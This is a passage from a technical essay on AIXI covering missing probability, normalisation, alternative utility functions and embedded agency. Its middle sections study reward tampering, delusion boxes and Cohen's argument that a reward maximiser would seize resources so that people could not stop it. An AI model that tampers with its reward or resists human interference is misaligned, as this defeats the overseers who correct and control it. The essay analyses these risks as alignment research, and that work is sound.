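Wyeth and Hutter instead interpret missing probability as a gap in the agent's knowledge. When a hypothesis stops making predictions, the agent doesn't know what comes next. This interpretation belongs to the theory of imprecise probability, which represents a belief by a set of distributions, called a credal set, when the evidence doesn't single out one of them.

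The credal set of a semimeasure ν contains every ordinary probability distribution p on unending histories with

p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A

In effect, we can distribute the probability missing at each history in any way over that history's infinite continuations. If 0.2 is missing after a history, one member of the set puts all of it on continuations that give the maximum reward forever, another puts it on the worst continuations, and others divide it.

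An agent with many distributions needs a rule for choosing. Wyeth and Hutter examine the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a return G that is never negative, it is

∫_0^∞ ν(G ≥ b) db

With ordinary probabilities, this is a standard formula for the expected value. With a semimeasure, ν(G ≥ b) includes the missing probability only if every continuation of the stopped history has a return of at least b. The result is the lowest expected return under any distribution in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected return.

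In the perilous environment, the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst that can follow a stop is a reward of 1 at every step. If the agent always chooses action 2, its worst-case return is 1 if the predictions stop before the first reward, 1.5 if they stop after one reward, 1.75 after two and so on. The formula adds up the area in layers. All the probability guarantees a return of at least 1, half of it guarantees at least 1.5, and a quarter guarantees at least 1.75:

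1 + 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.25 + 1/8 × 0.125 + … = 4/3

Always choosing action 1 still has value 1, because it leaves no probability missing. The agent now prefers action 2, the opposite of its choice under the recursive value, because missing probability no longer counts as an end to rewards. Pessimism doesn't cause the reversal, since action 2 gives a reward of at least 1 at every step under every distribution in the credal set, and action 1 always gives 1.

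Now suppose that 0 is also a possible reward, though neither action ever gives it. The worst continuation of a stopped history then gives reward 0 forever, so action 2 is worth 2/3 again and the agent chooses action 1 again. Wyeth and Hutter prove that whenever no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the Choquet integral of the return equals the recursive value. Standard AIXI thus makes the same choices whether we interpret missing probability as death or as ignorance combined with pessimism.

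In this second case the choice depends on the agent's pessimism. An agent that assumed an average reward above 1/2 after the predictions stop would choose action 2. Oddly, the choice also depends on a reward that neither action produces. The worst case depends on which percepts the designer has listed as possible, so adding an unused reward to the list can make an agent more cautious.

The two readings can lead to different choices when we shift the rewards. Every distribution in the credal set has a total probability of 1 and covers only unending histories, so adding c to all possible rewards raises every policy's Choquet value by c. With the list 0, 1 and 2, the values become 1 + c and 2/3 + c, and the agent prefers action 1 for every c. At c = −2, the possible rewards are −2, −1 and 0. Under the death reading the agent then prefers to stop, whereas under the worst-case reading it guards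 against a future of −2 at every step and takes action 1, the safe action, which gives a reward of −1.

The Choquet rule satisfies the independence axiom on the extended set of outcomes, unlike the earlier example of an agent that looks only at its worst possible return. For nonnegative returns, Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet integral is an ordinary expectation under P if each stopped history has the utility of its worst continuation. The death and ignorance readings therefore differ only in the utilities they give to stopped histories. But some utilities that the death reading allows, such as the partial return when rewards can be negative, have no Choquet form.

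Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't require pessimism. Best-case reasoning is equally compatible with the credal set, and it would value action 2 at 2 in the perilous environment. Wyeth treats the equality between the worst-case value and the recursive value as one piece of evidence that pessimism may be natural for agents of this kind, and says that its implications for rationality need further study.

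### Normalisation

Solomonoff preferred to remove the gap. His normalisation divides the probability of each possible next symbol by their sum:

ν_norm(s | x) = ν(xs) / Σ_b ν(xb)

If the next bit has probability 0.6 of being 1 and 0.2 of being 0, with the remaining 0.2 unassigned, the normalised probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Normalising the mixture this way is roughly equivalent to ignoring the hypotheses that have stopped producing output.

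In the perilous environment, normalisation makes the reward of 2 certain at every step, so always choosing action 2 has a value of 2. The table compares the treatments. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 under every treatment.

| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative value | 0 | Action 1 |
| Recursive value (death) | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Worst case, 0 is a possible reward | 2/3 | Action 1 |
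| Worst case, lowest possible reward is 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Normalisation | 2 | Action 2 |

The best argument for normalisation comes from prediction. Lattimore and colleagues consider sequences in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits may be anything, even a sequence that no program could produce. They prove that the probability the normalised mixture gives to the correct even bit tends to 1. More generally, the normalised mixture learns any computable rule that correctly predicts some of the bits and makes no prediction about the others. Their practical example is a stream of pictures of letters, each followed by its label, where the labels follow a simple rule even if the pictures follow no computable law.

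Without normalisation, the same mixture can fail. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of this kind for which the probability of the correct even bit doesn't tend to 1, because the mixture repeatedly assigns a large share of the probability to neither bit. This is to be expected if the missing probability is a defect in the predictions rather than a real chance that the sequence will end. The failure is mild, because dividing both bits' probabilities by their sum doesn't change which is larger, so a predictor that guesses the more probable bit does equally well with or without normalisation. The result also covers only pure prediction, not agents whose actions affect what they see.

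Normalisation can change which action looks best to an agent, a problem that a predictor doesn't have. Each action leaves a different share of the probability missing, so the agent divides by a different number for each one. Suppose hypotheses with 99.9% of the weight predict no further percepts after a jump off a cliff, and the remaining 0.1% predict a reward of 1 at every step. Staying put gives a reward of 0.9 at every step. The recursive value of jumping is 0.001, but normalisation raises it to 1, so the agent jumps. This is disastrous if the missing probability means death. Even if it means only that most hypotheses make no prediction, the agent is risking its whole future on a hypothesis with very little weight.

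Lattimore and colleagues also note that there is more than one way to normalise, though they call Solomonoff's version the most attractive philosophically and technically. Consider two hypotheses with weight 1/2 each. The first predicts a 1 with certainty. The second predicts a 0 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. The mixture gives 1/2 to the 1 and 1/4 to the 0, which Solomonoff's method turns into 2/3 and 1/3. If we normalise each hypothesis before mixing, the second predicts a 0 with certainty and the mixture gives 1/2 to each symbol. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, though they would welcome a philosophically justified one.

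Sterkenburg objects that normalisation defeats the purpose of admitting defective hypotheses. They were included so that a program could approximate the mixture from below, which is no longer possible after normalisation. Lattimore and colleagues reply in effect that nothing practical is lost, since predicting the next symbol requires dividing one probability by another, and that ratio can't be approximated from below even without normalisation.

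If approximation from below doesn't matter, Sterkenburg sees little reason not to start with a mixture of computable distributions that never stop. For AIXI, this would make the recursive, iterative, worst-case and normalised values all equal, and adding a constant to every reward would be harmless. Such a mixture can be even further from computable. Leike and Hutter discuss one that keeps only the programs whose output never ends. No program can produce successive guesses at its probabilities that are sure to converge to the right values, although this is possible for Solomonoff's normalised mixture.

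## Utility functions other than the reward sum

AIXI's reward is part of its percept, so the supervisor's opinion of the work reaches the agent only as a number in its input. AIXI maximises that number, whatever causes it. If a cleaning robot can get a reward of 1 either by cleaning a room or by writing a 1 into the memory cell where the supervisor's score is stored, the reward counts the same towards its expected return either way.

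According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users tried to train it to do. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published a longer argument for the same conclusion about advanced agents in general. Cohen restates and defends each of its six assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

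### Why a reward maximiser would tamper with its reward

The argument compares two explanations of the robot's rewards. The designer hopes the robot will learn the room explanation, that reward comes from clean rooms. Under the cell explanation, reward is whatever number the memory cell holds. Both predict the same percepts as long as the robot only cleans. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI starts out uncertain about the reward function as well as the dynamics of its environment, so it gives weight to both explanations.

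Cohen's assumptions, in slightly simplified wording, are these:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably doesn't start with a large bias against the cell explanation.
4. Some experiment can separate the two explanations, and it costs little according to either of them.
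5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the first two by definition. Its mixture contains every computable explanation, and its recursion counts the later rewards that an experiment makes possible. Bias and cost depend on the numbers. Suppose cleaning earns 0.6 per step under both explanations. Overwriting the cell earns 1 per step if the cell explanation is true and 0 if the room explanation is. Let p be the weight of the cell explanation, and suppose no other hypothesis matters. Trying the overwrite once changes the expected reward at that step from 0.6 to p, and with probability p it adds 0.4 to every reward after that. With geometric discounting, trying it now is better than never trying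 it if

p · (1 + 0.4γ/(1 − γ)) > 0.6

| γ | Smallest p at which AIXI runs the experiment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.15% |

At γ = 0.99, AIXI runs the experiment even if the cell explanation takes six more bits to describe than the room explanation. At γ = 0.999, it does so even if the difference is nine bits. The top row shows why Cohen considers short-sightedness a straightforward reason to doubt the assumption that the experiment sacrifices little reward.

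Six or nine bits isn't much, so the bias matters. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably have a huge bias towards "reward comes from winning", because the alternative has to describe a whole planet with a computer on it that simulates chess. An agent that works in the physical world needs a model of that world anyway, and picking out one memory cell in it adds comparatively little to the description. A recording error could also accidentally take the place of the experiment. If the supervisor enters the wrong score even once, that rules out any version of the room explanation that allows for no errors.

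Once the overwrite has worked, the agent's return depends on how long it can keep the cell at 1, so it gains from anything that makes interference less likely. The argument uses the last two assumptions to conclude that the agent would seize resources and infrastructure and that people couldn't stop it. These assumptions concern the physical world and human defences, and AIXI's definition doesn't settle whether they hold. Cohen has proposed sealing a short-sighted agent in a box with its human operator until the episode ends, a design meant to escape the fifth assumption.

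Critics mostly dispute that a trained agent would pursue reward at all. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting the reward, and denies that training with rewards generally produces one. A later note limits the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of planning with a model of the world. AIXI is a reward optimizer by definition, so the objection does not affect the argument about AIXI, but it weakens the case for using AIXI as a guide to what such training produces.

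Cohen answers with an agent that is repeatedly dropped into unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to test ideas about where reward comes from, and it would then find that the same strategy works elsewhere. The critics reply that people do this using prior ideas of what counts as success. I think Cohen's example doesn't show enough, since an agent could study the score closely and still not want a score it got by cheating.

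### An agent that can alter its own inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, isolate the problem in a thought experiment. Everything the agent observes first passes through a "delusion box" that the agent controls. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the outside world and a small program d for the box. If the world sends the observation o, the agent receives d(o). At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged.

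A reward maximiser can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, since it yields 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 otherwise. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For r̄ = 0.6, that is 71%. The bound rests on the most cautious assumptions, so the agent may switch much earlier. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as high as necessary. AIXI might not explore enough, because it never tests hypotheses that it considers too unlikely.

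Replacing the reward with some other utility doesn't automatically help. Ring and Orseau compare four agents:

| Agent | Utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest percept | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that the goal is reached, halved for each step of delay | Shows itself the shortest sequence that counts as success |
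| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the less probable its history was in advance | Avoids constant use, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

If the goal takes ten steps to reach and three to fake, the goal-seeking agent prefers the box once P exceeds 2^{−7}, or about 0.8%. It also blinds itself, because it has to overwrite its observations, whereas the reward-seeking agent can change the reward and leave the rest of the percept unchanged. These results rest on informal arguments, not complete proofs.

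### Utility over histories and over programs

The goal-seeking agent's utility depends on observations alone. A designer could instead replace the return with a utility function u of the complete history, including the actions. The value of a policy would then be the expectation of u. The designer could assign low utility to every history in which the robot covers its camera, but u would have to detect every trick of this kind from a list of actions and percepts. Cohen objects that we would need to know what each such list implies about the state of the world and write that knowledge into a program.

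Alex Mennen's 2012 variant of AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter cite as a forerunner of their own, applies the utility to the world behind the percepts. In the version of AIXI that sums over the programs q that fit the history, weighted by their length ℓ(q), Mennen replaces the sum of rewards with a function U of the program and the agent's actions. The agent then maximises

Σ_q 2^{−ℓ(q)} U(q, a_1 a_2 a_3 …)

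A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in the simulated world, including what the sensors don't detect. Suppose a robot's camera shows a clean floor. In one program the floor is clean, and in another it is dirty but a photograph of a clean floor covers the lens. A utility function based on percepts must assign both the same value, but a function U of the program and the actions can assign 1 to the first and 0 to the second. The robot then gains no utility by taping a photograph over the lens, because the floor stays dirty in the programs it uses to predict the result.

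The new difficulty is writing U. It has to assign a value to every program in the sum, and a program is just a string of bits that turns actions into percepts. One program might simulate the floor atom by atom. Another might generate the camera images by a shortcut, with no part of the calculation that corresponds to a floor. Neither program indicates which part of its calculation U should evaluate.

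Two programs may produce the same percepts for every possible sequence of actions and still differ in U. No evidence can then change their relative weights, which depend only on the programs' lengths.

### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent learn a model first and then apply the utility to what the model says is going on. The model q_0 is the single program that best explains the history, taking both its fit and its prior probability into account. In place of r_t, the value function uses

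u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q_0) · u_{q_0}(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. If the utility is 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, and the model gives a probability of 0.8 that the floor is clean, then u(h) = 0.8.

Hibbard tests the idea on a small world with three true-or-false variables. The agent can see two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. The world mostly follows a fixed cycle, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one variable takes the wrong value. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite its own observations. While it watches the world, it can work out the hidden variable exactly from its previous observation. If it stops watching, its estimate is right 99% of the time at first, but this accuracy then falls towards 50%. The agent leaves its observations alone because faking them would lower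 its expected utility.

This protection depends on uncertainty. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its sensors accurate. Hibbard also gives only worked examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

The harder problem is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so there is no fixed vocabulary in which to state the goal. Hibbard gives the example of a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent will learn variables that predict its percepts, but none will be labelled "John Smith" or "healthy", and renaming them would not change the predictions. The designer therefore has to start with a description of the goal, perhaps with photographs and an address, that an algorithm later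 matches to a structure in the model.

That match can fail in several ways. In the three-variable world, the description "the variable that the agent doesn't observe" works because the learned model has exactly one such variable. The description would refer to nothing if the model had no such variable, and it would be ambiguous if the model had two. The match may also change as the agent keeps learning. If a better model represents molecules where the old one represented people, the description has to be matched again to something in the new model.

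According to Hibbard, a designer who knows the environment completely, as in chess, can define the utility directly on the parts of a prewritten model. A designer who knows something about the environment, as with the physical world, may be able to specify those parts by description, but one who knows nothing can't use a model-based utility. AIXI assumes only that its environment is computable, which is very close to knowing nothing, so using a model-based utility gives up much of AIXI's generality. Hibbard replies that rewards also require assumptions, because a designer must know a lot about an environment to be sure that its rewards direct the agent correctly.

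A model can also be plainly wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Agents that seek knowledge

Knowledge-seeking agents avoid the vocabulary problem because their utility refers only to their own beliefs. Aslanides traces them to Laurent Orseau's work from 2011 on and considers it an advantage that they don't depend on arbitrary reward signals. What counts as knowledge still depends on the class of hypotheses and the prior.

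The knowledge-seeking agent has two main versions. The entropy-seeking agent replaces the reward with surprise, −log₂ ξ(e | ha), which is large when the mixture gave the percept e a low probability. The information-seeking agent replaces it with information gain, the amount by which the percept reduces the entropy of the agent's weights over environments. Entropy measures how spread out these weights are. It is 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight and 1 bit when two hypotheses have half each.

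In the earlier two-button example, the hypotheses that button B pays and that it doesn't have weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The entropy of these weights is

0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 0.88 bits

Pressing B settles the question, so the agent gains 0.88 bits of information from it and none from pressing A. The information-seeking agent therefore tries B whatever the discount, whereas AIXI tries it only if the later reward has enough weight. Leike observes that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance exploration against exploitation.

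The two versions respond differently to noise. Suppose a third button displays eight random dots, each black or white with equal probability, and the agent already knows this. Every press brings 8 bits of surprise but no information about which hypothesis is true, so the entropy-seeking agent presses it for ever and the information-seeking agent ignores it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) accordingly gives a guarantee for both agents only in deterministic computable environments, where each eventually does as well by its own standard as an agent that knows the environment. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

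*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* shows that the entropy-seeking agent may fail to explore if it uses the mixture without normalising it, because the mixture's probabilities can sum to less than 1. For example, suppose only one percept can follow an action, and the mixture gives it probability 1/2 and leaves the other half unassigned. The formula for expected surprise gives 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, although the agent knows what it will see if it sees anything. An action with two possible percepts, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, scores only 0.29 bits. Normalising raises the single percept's probability to 1 and reduces its score to 0.

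Neither agent is much use to a designer who wants clean floors. Once the information-seeking agent knows what both buttons do, it has no reason to press the one that gives reward. It also has no reason to avoid a destructive experiment, unless the damage would stop it from learning more.

### Any continuous utility

Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI that covers a whole class of goals. Its utility function u gives a non-negative number to every unending history and to every finite history at which the interaction might stop. Percepts no longer have to contain rewards. The value of a policy π is

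V_{ξ,u}^π = ∫ u dP

where P is the probability distribution over stopped and unending histories that results when π meets the mixture ξ. This is ordinary expected utility, and the agent follows a policy that maximises it. Standard AIXI is the case where u is the return collected before any stop. Wyeth and Hutter developed the mathematics partly with AI alignment in mind, where a utility that the user can specify may be desirable. The definition leaves open how to write one down, so the problem of describing a clean floor remains.

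The utility must be continuous. This means that for any unending history and any tolerance ε, there must be a step after which nothing that happens, including the interaction stopping, can change the utility by more than ε. The endlessly waiting agent's utility is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, it could still end up with either 0 or almost 1.

Continuity secures an optimal policy in three steps:

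1. For each ε, a single number of steps n is enough for all histories. Otherwise, the beginnings that leave more than ε undecided would form an infinite tree. Actions and percepts are finite in number, so each point in the tree has finitely many branches, and by a result called Kőnig's lemma the tree must contain an unending path. The utility of the history along that path would never settle to within ε, which contradicts continuity.
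2. Two policies that act alike for the first n steps give the same probabilities to everything that happens in those steps, so their expected utilities differ by at most ε.
3. Expected utility therefore changes continuously from policy to policy. The set of policies is compact, as in the proof for discounted rewards, so some policy attains the maximum.

The first step also implies that u is bounded, so expected utility can't diverge as it does with unbounded rewards.

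A continuous utility function always has an optimal policy, but some discontinuous ones do too. The earlier utility function that rewards only choosing action a forever is discontinuous, and its optimal policy is to always choose a. By requiring continuity, the definition excludes some goals that an agent could pursue perfectly well. It still allows many goals that no sum of rewards with fixed weights can express, such as the square root of the return or any function of the first thousand steps.

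A discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is continuous whenever the weights have a finite sum, because the rewards after step n contribute at most Γ_{n+1}, the sum of the remaining weights, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The first 10 steps determine the return to within 0.001 with the weights 2^{−t}, while the quadratic weights 1/(t(t+1)) require 999 steps.

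## What the separation of agent and environment assumes

A different utility function changes what the agent pursues, but the agent still acts on its world from outside. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can reach him. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to understand. The essay uses AIXI as its theoretical model of agents like Alexei. Real robots and running programs are like Emmy.

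### Five assumptions

The dualistic model combines five assumptions:

1. Agent and environment affect each other only through two fixed channels, one for actions and one for percepts.
2. Nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. The agent adapts to what it perceives, but the rule by which it adapts never changes.
3. Computation costs nothing inside the environment. The world waits while the agent thinks, and thinking uses no energy and gives off no heat. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that an actual agent built to AIXI's definition would compute for ever and never act.
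4. Actions are free inputs in ν(e || a). The agent chooses them and never predicts them.
5. The agent is harder to compute than any environment it considers. The environments in the mixture are lower semicomputable, but AIXI's own choices are not, so none of these environments contains AIXI.

Untimed chess against an ordinary chess program satisfies all five assumptions. The opponent's moves arrive as percepts, no position on the board can alter the player, and the position doesn't change while the player thinks. A turn-based video game works the same way. With a chess clock, thinking uses up the player's time. If the opponent is another AIXI, the environment is no longer easier to compute than the agent, so the mixture doesn't include that environment.

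A robot in a building violates every assumption behind the separation of agent and environment. Radiation can flip bits in its memory, its processor warms the room, and people can read or rewrite its code. A complete physical description of the building would already include what the robot does, and the robot can't have more computing power than the building that contains it.

### The anvil argument

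Suppose an approximation of AIXI controls a robot that can drop an anvil on its own computer. The expectimax calculation treats this action like any other and takes the maximum over the next action after every possible percept. AIXI therefore evaluates dropping the anvil as if AIXI will still be there afterwards to choose the best response. Its hypotheses can describe what the anvil does to the computer's hardware, but none of them can represent the anvil stopping or damaging the process that chooses the actions. Critics conclude that AIXI might drop the anvil to see what happens.

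*The Problem with AIXI* presents the argument as a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender. The critic grants that AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory cells. But it would still assume that its future actions will depend on everything it remembers now, whatever happens to those cells. It might also learn how its camera works and expect to see better with the lens removed. People avoid such mistakes partly because they have seen others die and recognize that they are the same kind of being. AIXI can predict what an anvil does to other robots, but it can't express the belief that it is a robot like them.

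The defender suggests adding hypotheses that end, but AIXI's mixture already includes programs that stop producing percepts, and the recursive value counts everything after a stop as 0. The mixture also includes environments where the reward stays at 0 forever after the anvil falls, whatever the agent does. The dispute is therefore about how much weight these hypotheses get, because an agent that gave them most of the weight would leave the anvil alone, even though it would have no concept of its own destruction.

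The critic argues that these hypotheses get too little weight, because a program that reproduces the agent's experience so far and then adds a new kind of ending is longer than one that continues as before. If the ending takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the other's weight. As with the untested cliff, nothing that happens before the anvil falls can change this ratio. But the program that continues as before isn't always shorter. A program that simulates the physical world and reads off the signal in the camera's cable has to output something when the cable is gone, and an endless row of zeros may be the shortest option.

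Small weights can decide the matter. Suppose a very patient agent earns 0.6 per step and considers three possible results of dropping the anvil. It may change nothing, raise the reward to 1 for ever, or lower it to 0 for ever. If the windfall has weight p and the disaster has weight d, dropping the anvil is worth

0.6 + 0.4p − 0.6d

per step. The agent drops it whenever p is more than 1.5 times d, even if both are one in a million. Its safety depends on whether it considers a disaster more plausible than a windfall, and AIXI's definition alone doesn't guarantee that.

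### Protection through rewards and pain

The defender's other proposal is to leave the hypotheses alone and train the robot. Supervisors lower the reward a little when it lifts the anvil and raise it when it backs away from a cliff. The critic in *The Problem with AIXI* raises several difficulties:

- Some dangers give no warning. Penalties can keep a robot away from cliffs altogether, but a robot that rescues mountaineers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal.
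- The robot learns what its supervisors consider dangerous. If it expects them to overlook an unfamiliar threat, it expects no penalty.
- Small, passing penalties don't teach it to expect a permanent loss, so it may still jump to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom.
- It sees the supervisors' hands move towards the button before each penalty. When they are away, it has reason to test whether the cliff still costs anything.

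A designer can give the agent pain sensors that detect pressure and heat, so that damage to its casing automatically lowers the reward even when no supervisor is present. AIXI can then learn to avoid the causes of pain long before it has a good model of its hardware, and the designer never has to define what counts as its body.

This also bears on a common defence of AIXI, that people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly kept themselves alive. Pain protected them, and people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly. Pain protects best against damage that comes in degrees, because an agent that has felt small knocks can extrapolate to large ones. It can't learn this way about a threat that causes no pain before it kills.

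### A game that requires self-modification

The anvil changes the agent's program from outside, but in other examples the agent has to change its program itself. Botworld is a simulated grid, built by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which the robots' programs are part of the world and other robots can inspect them.

One Botworld game has two cells and lasts five steps. The player's robot starts on the left with cargo worth $1, and a trader called Omega starts on the right with cargo worth $100. Omega will swap cargo with the robot at step 3, but before trading it reads the first eight registers of the robot's memory. It trades only if they contain, in a prescribed form, a program that will drop the robot's cargo and then wait. After the trade, the robot can pick up the $100 cargo at step 4 and carry it home at step 5.

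A short, fixed program wins the $100. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, never wins it, even if the game repeats forever. AIXItl fails because it controls only the register that holds its next command, and Omega tests the registers that hold its program. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, so AIXI would fail in the same way if Botworld's machines could run it.

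An AIXItl outside Botworld could design a winning program for the robot, so the failure comes from putting the agent inside. One could connect AIXItl's output to its own program memory, but the result would no longer be AIXItl. After the first rewrite, nothing guarantees that the new program still has a model of its environment.

Losing one game of this kind proves little by itself. Orseau and Ring observe that once the environment contains the agent's code, for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as all others in every environment. Omega's test is different because, like a contract, it is open to any agent that can bind itself in the required form, and doesn't single out AIXItl.

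### Heat, radiation and corrupted actions

Nate Soares proposed a related game about the physical side effects of computation. A box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could crack the box and take all ten, but only by doing a very large amount of computation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent.

Wyeth (2025) considers the example weak in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. If an approximation of AIXI can choose which computations to run, it will learn that some of them make it lose the prizes, just as it learns anything else. If it can't choose, the test is unfair, though the agent can still learn to predict the heat.

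Wyeth considers the problem more serious when the hardware outputs actions that the agent didn't choose. In an example Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot is cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor. AIXI plans its actions and doesn't predict them, so it would keep returning to such a room, intending to behave properly this time.

Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step in the corridor. In the radioactive room, the action "clean" earns 1 and "drop" earns 0, but half the time radiation swaps the chosen action for the other one. The history records the action performed after any swap, so every recorded "clean" has a reward of 1 and every recorded "drop" has a reward of 0. AIXI concludes that choosing "clean" always earns 1, so it enters the room and earns 0.5 per step on average. More experience doesn't help, because AIXI treats each recorded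 "drop" as its own poor choice rather than as evidence about the room.

This behaviour depends on what AIXI does after actions it wouldn't have chosen, which the optimal value at the start of its life does not determine. The usual extension accepts the recorded actions and acts optimally from then on. Wyeth describes hardened AIXI, an alternative invented with Hutter. It ignores the recorded actions and works out at every step which actions AIXI would have chosen, given the percepts. In the radioactive room, its reconstructed history always contains "clean", followed sometimes by a reward of 1 and sometimes by 0. It learns that choosing to clean there earns 0.5 on average, so it stays in the corridor.

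The same construction covers corruption in general. Let f(a′_i | a′_{<i} a_i e_{<i}) be the probability that the hardware outputs a′_i when the agent chose a_i. We can combine the corruption with the true environment μ into a new environment:

μ_f(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) = Σ_{a′_{1:t}} μ(e_{1:t} || a′_{1:t}) · Π_{i=1}^{t} f(a′_i | a′_{<i} a_i e_{<i})

The environment μ_f takes the chosen actions as its inputs. Hardened AIXI on corrupted hardware in μ has the same expected return as ordinary AIXI on perfect hardware in μ_f. If f is computable, μ_f is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and the agent can learn about the corruption as it learns any other fact about the world.

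This suggests a way to prevent the anvil drop. Engineers could first interfere with the hardware in small, harmless ways. The simplest explanation of the results would involve the physics of the hardware, which would also predict severe and permanent corruption from an anvil. The agent would then avoid the anvil without believing that the hardware produces its choices.

The argument requires the engineers to prepare carefully, and the equality holds only for exact AIXI. A real approximation can't reconstruct AIXI's choices perfectly. With more computing power, it might regard its earlier mistakes as corruption and seek still more power to prevent them, but nobody has proved that it would.

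### Actions as choices and actions as evidence

Hardened AIXI still treats its actions as inputs. An embedded agent could instead predict them along with everything else, using a joint distribution over actions and percepts. Each hypothesis ν then gives a probability to the whole history a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 …, and its weight once the agent has taken action a_t is

w(ν | h_{<t} a_t) = w_ν · ν(h_{<t} a_t) / ξ(h_{<t} a_t)

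where ξ is here the mixture of the joint distributions. A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's own actions well. With AIXI's ν(e || a), only percepts can change the weights.

This difference corresponds to a dispute between two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, as if the agent set the action from outside. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken it. AIXI's notation assumes the causal view, while a joint distribution leads to the evidential one.

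Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The agent considers two hypotheses equally likely, that programs like itself cooperate 90% of the time and that they cooperate 10% of the time. Under either hypothesis, the agent and its copy decide independently.

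| Reading | Chance that the twin cooperates if the agent cooperates | Chance that the twin cooperates if the agent defects | Expected reward for cooperating | Expected reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, ν(e \|\| a) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Evidential, joint distribution | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.492 | 0.344 |

On the evidential reading, cooperating raises the weight of the cooperative hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, so the agent expects its twin to cooperate too. A causal decision theorist objects that the choice doesn't influence the twin, and that defecting earns more whatever the twin does. An evidential decision theorist replies that two identical agents that accept this objection get 0.2 each, while two that reject it get 0.6 each.

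AIXI can also learn to cooperate with a copy of itself. It receives the copy's move as a percept after its own action, so its mixture includes an environment in which the copy repeats that action. AIXI would need evidence from earlier rounds to believe it is in that environment, and it would treat the matching move as an effect of its own choice. It couldn't infer that the moves would match from the fact that both run the same program.

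When an agent plans several steps ahead, an evidential theory must also specify whether the agent should update in advance on the actions it intends to take later. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) formalises two approaches to such planning.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history, including the actions. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, but without proof. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI. Its predictions for the percepts are

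ξ^U(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) = Π_{k=1}^{t} ξ_U(e_k | h_{<k} a_k)

where ξ_U is Solomonoff's mixture over complete histories. Joint AIXI is an optimal policy for ξ^U. It updates on past actions and on the one it is considering, but not in advance on those it plans to take later.

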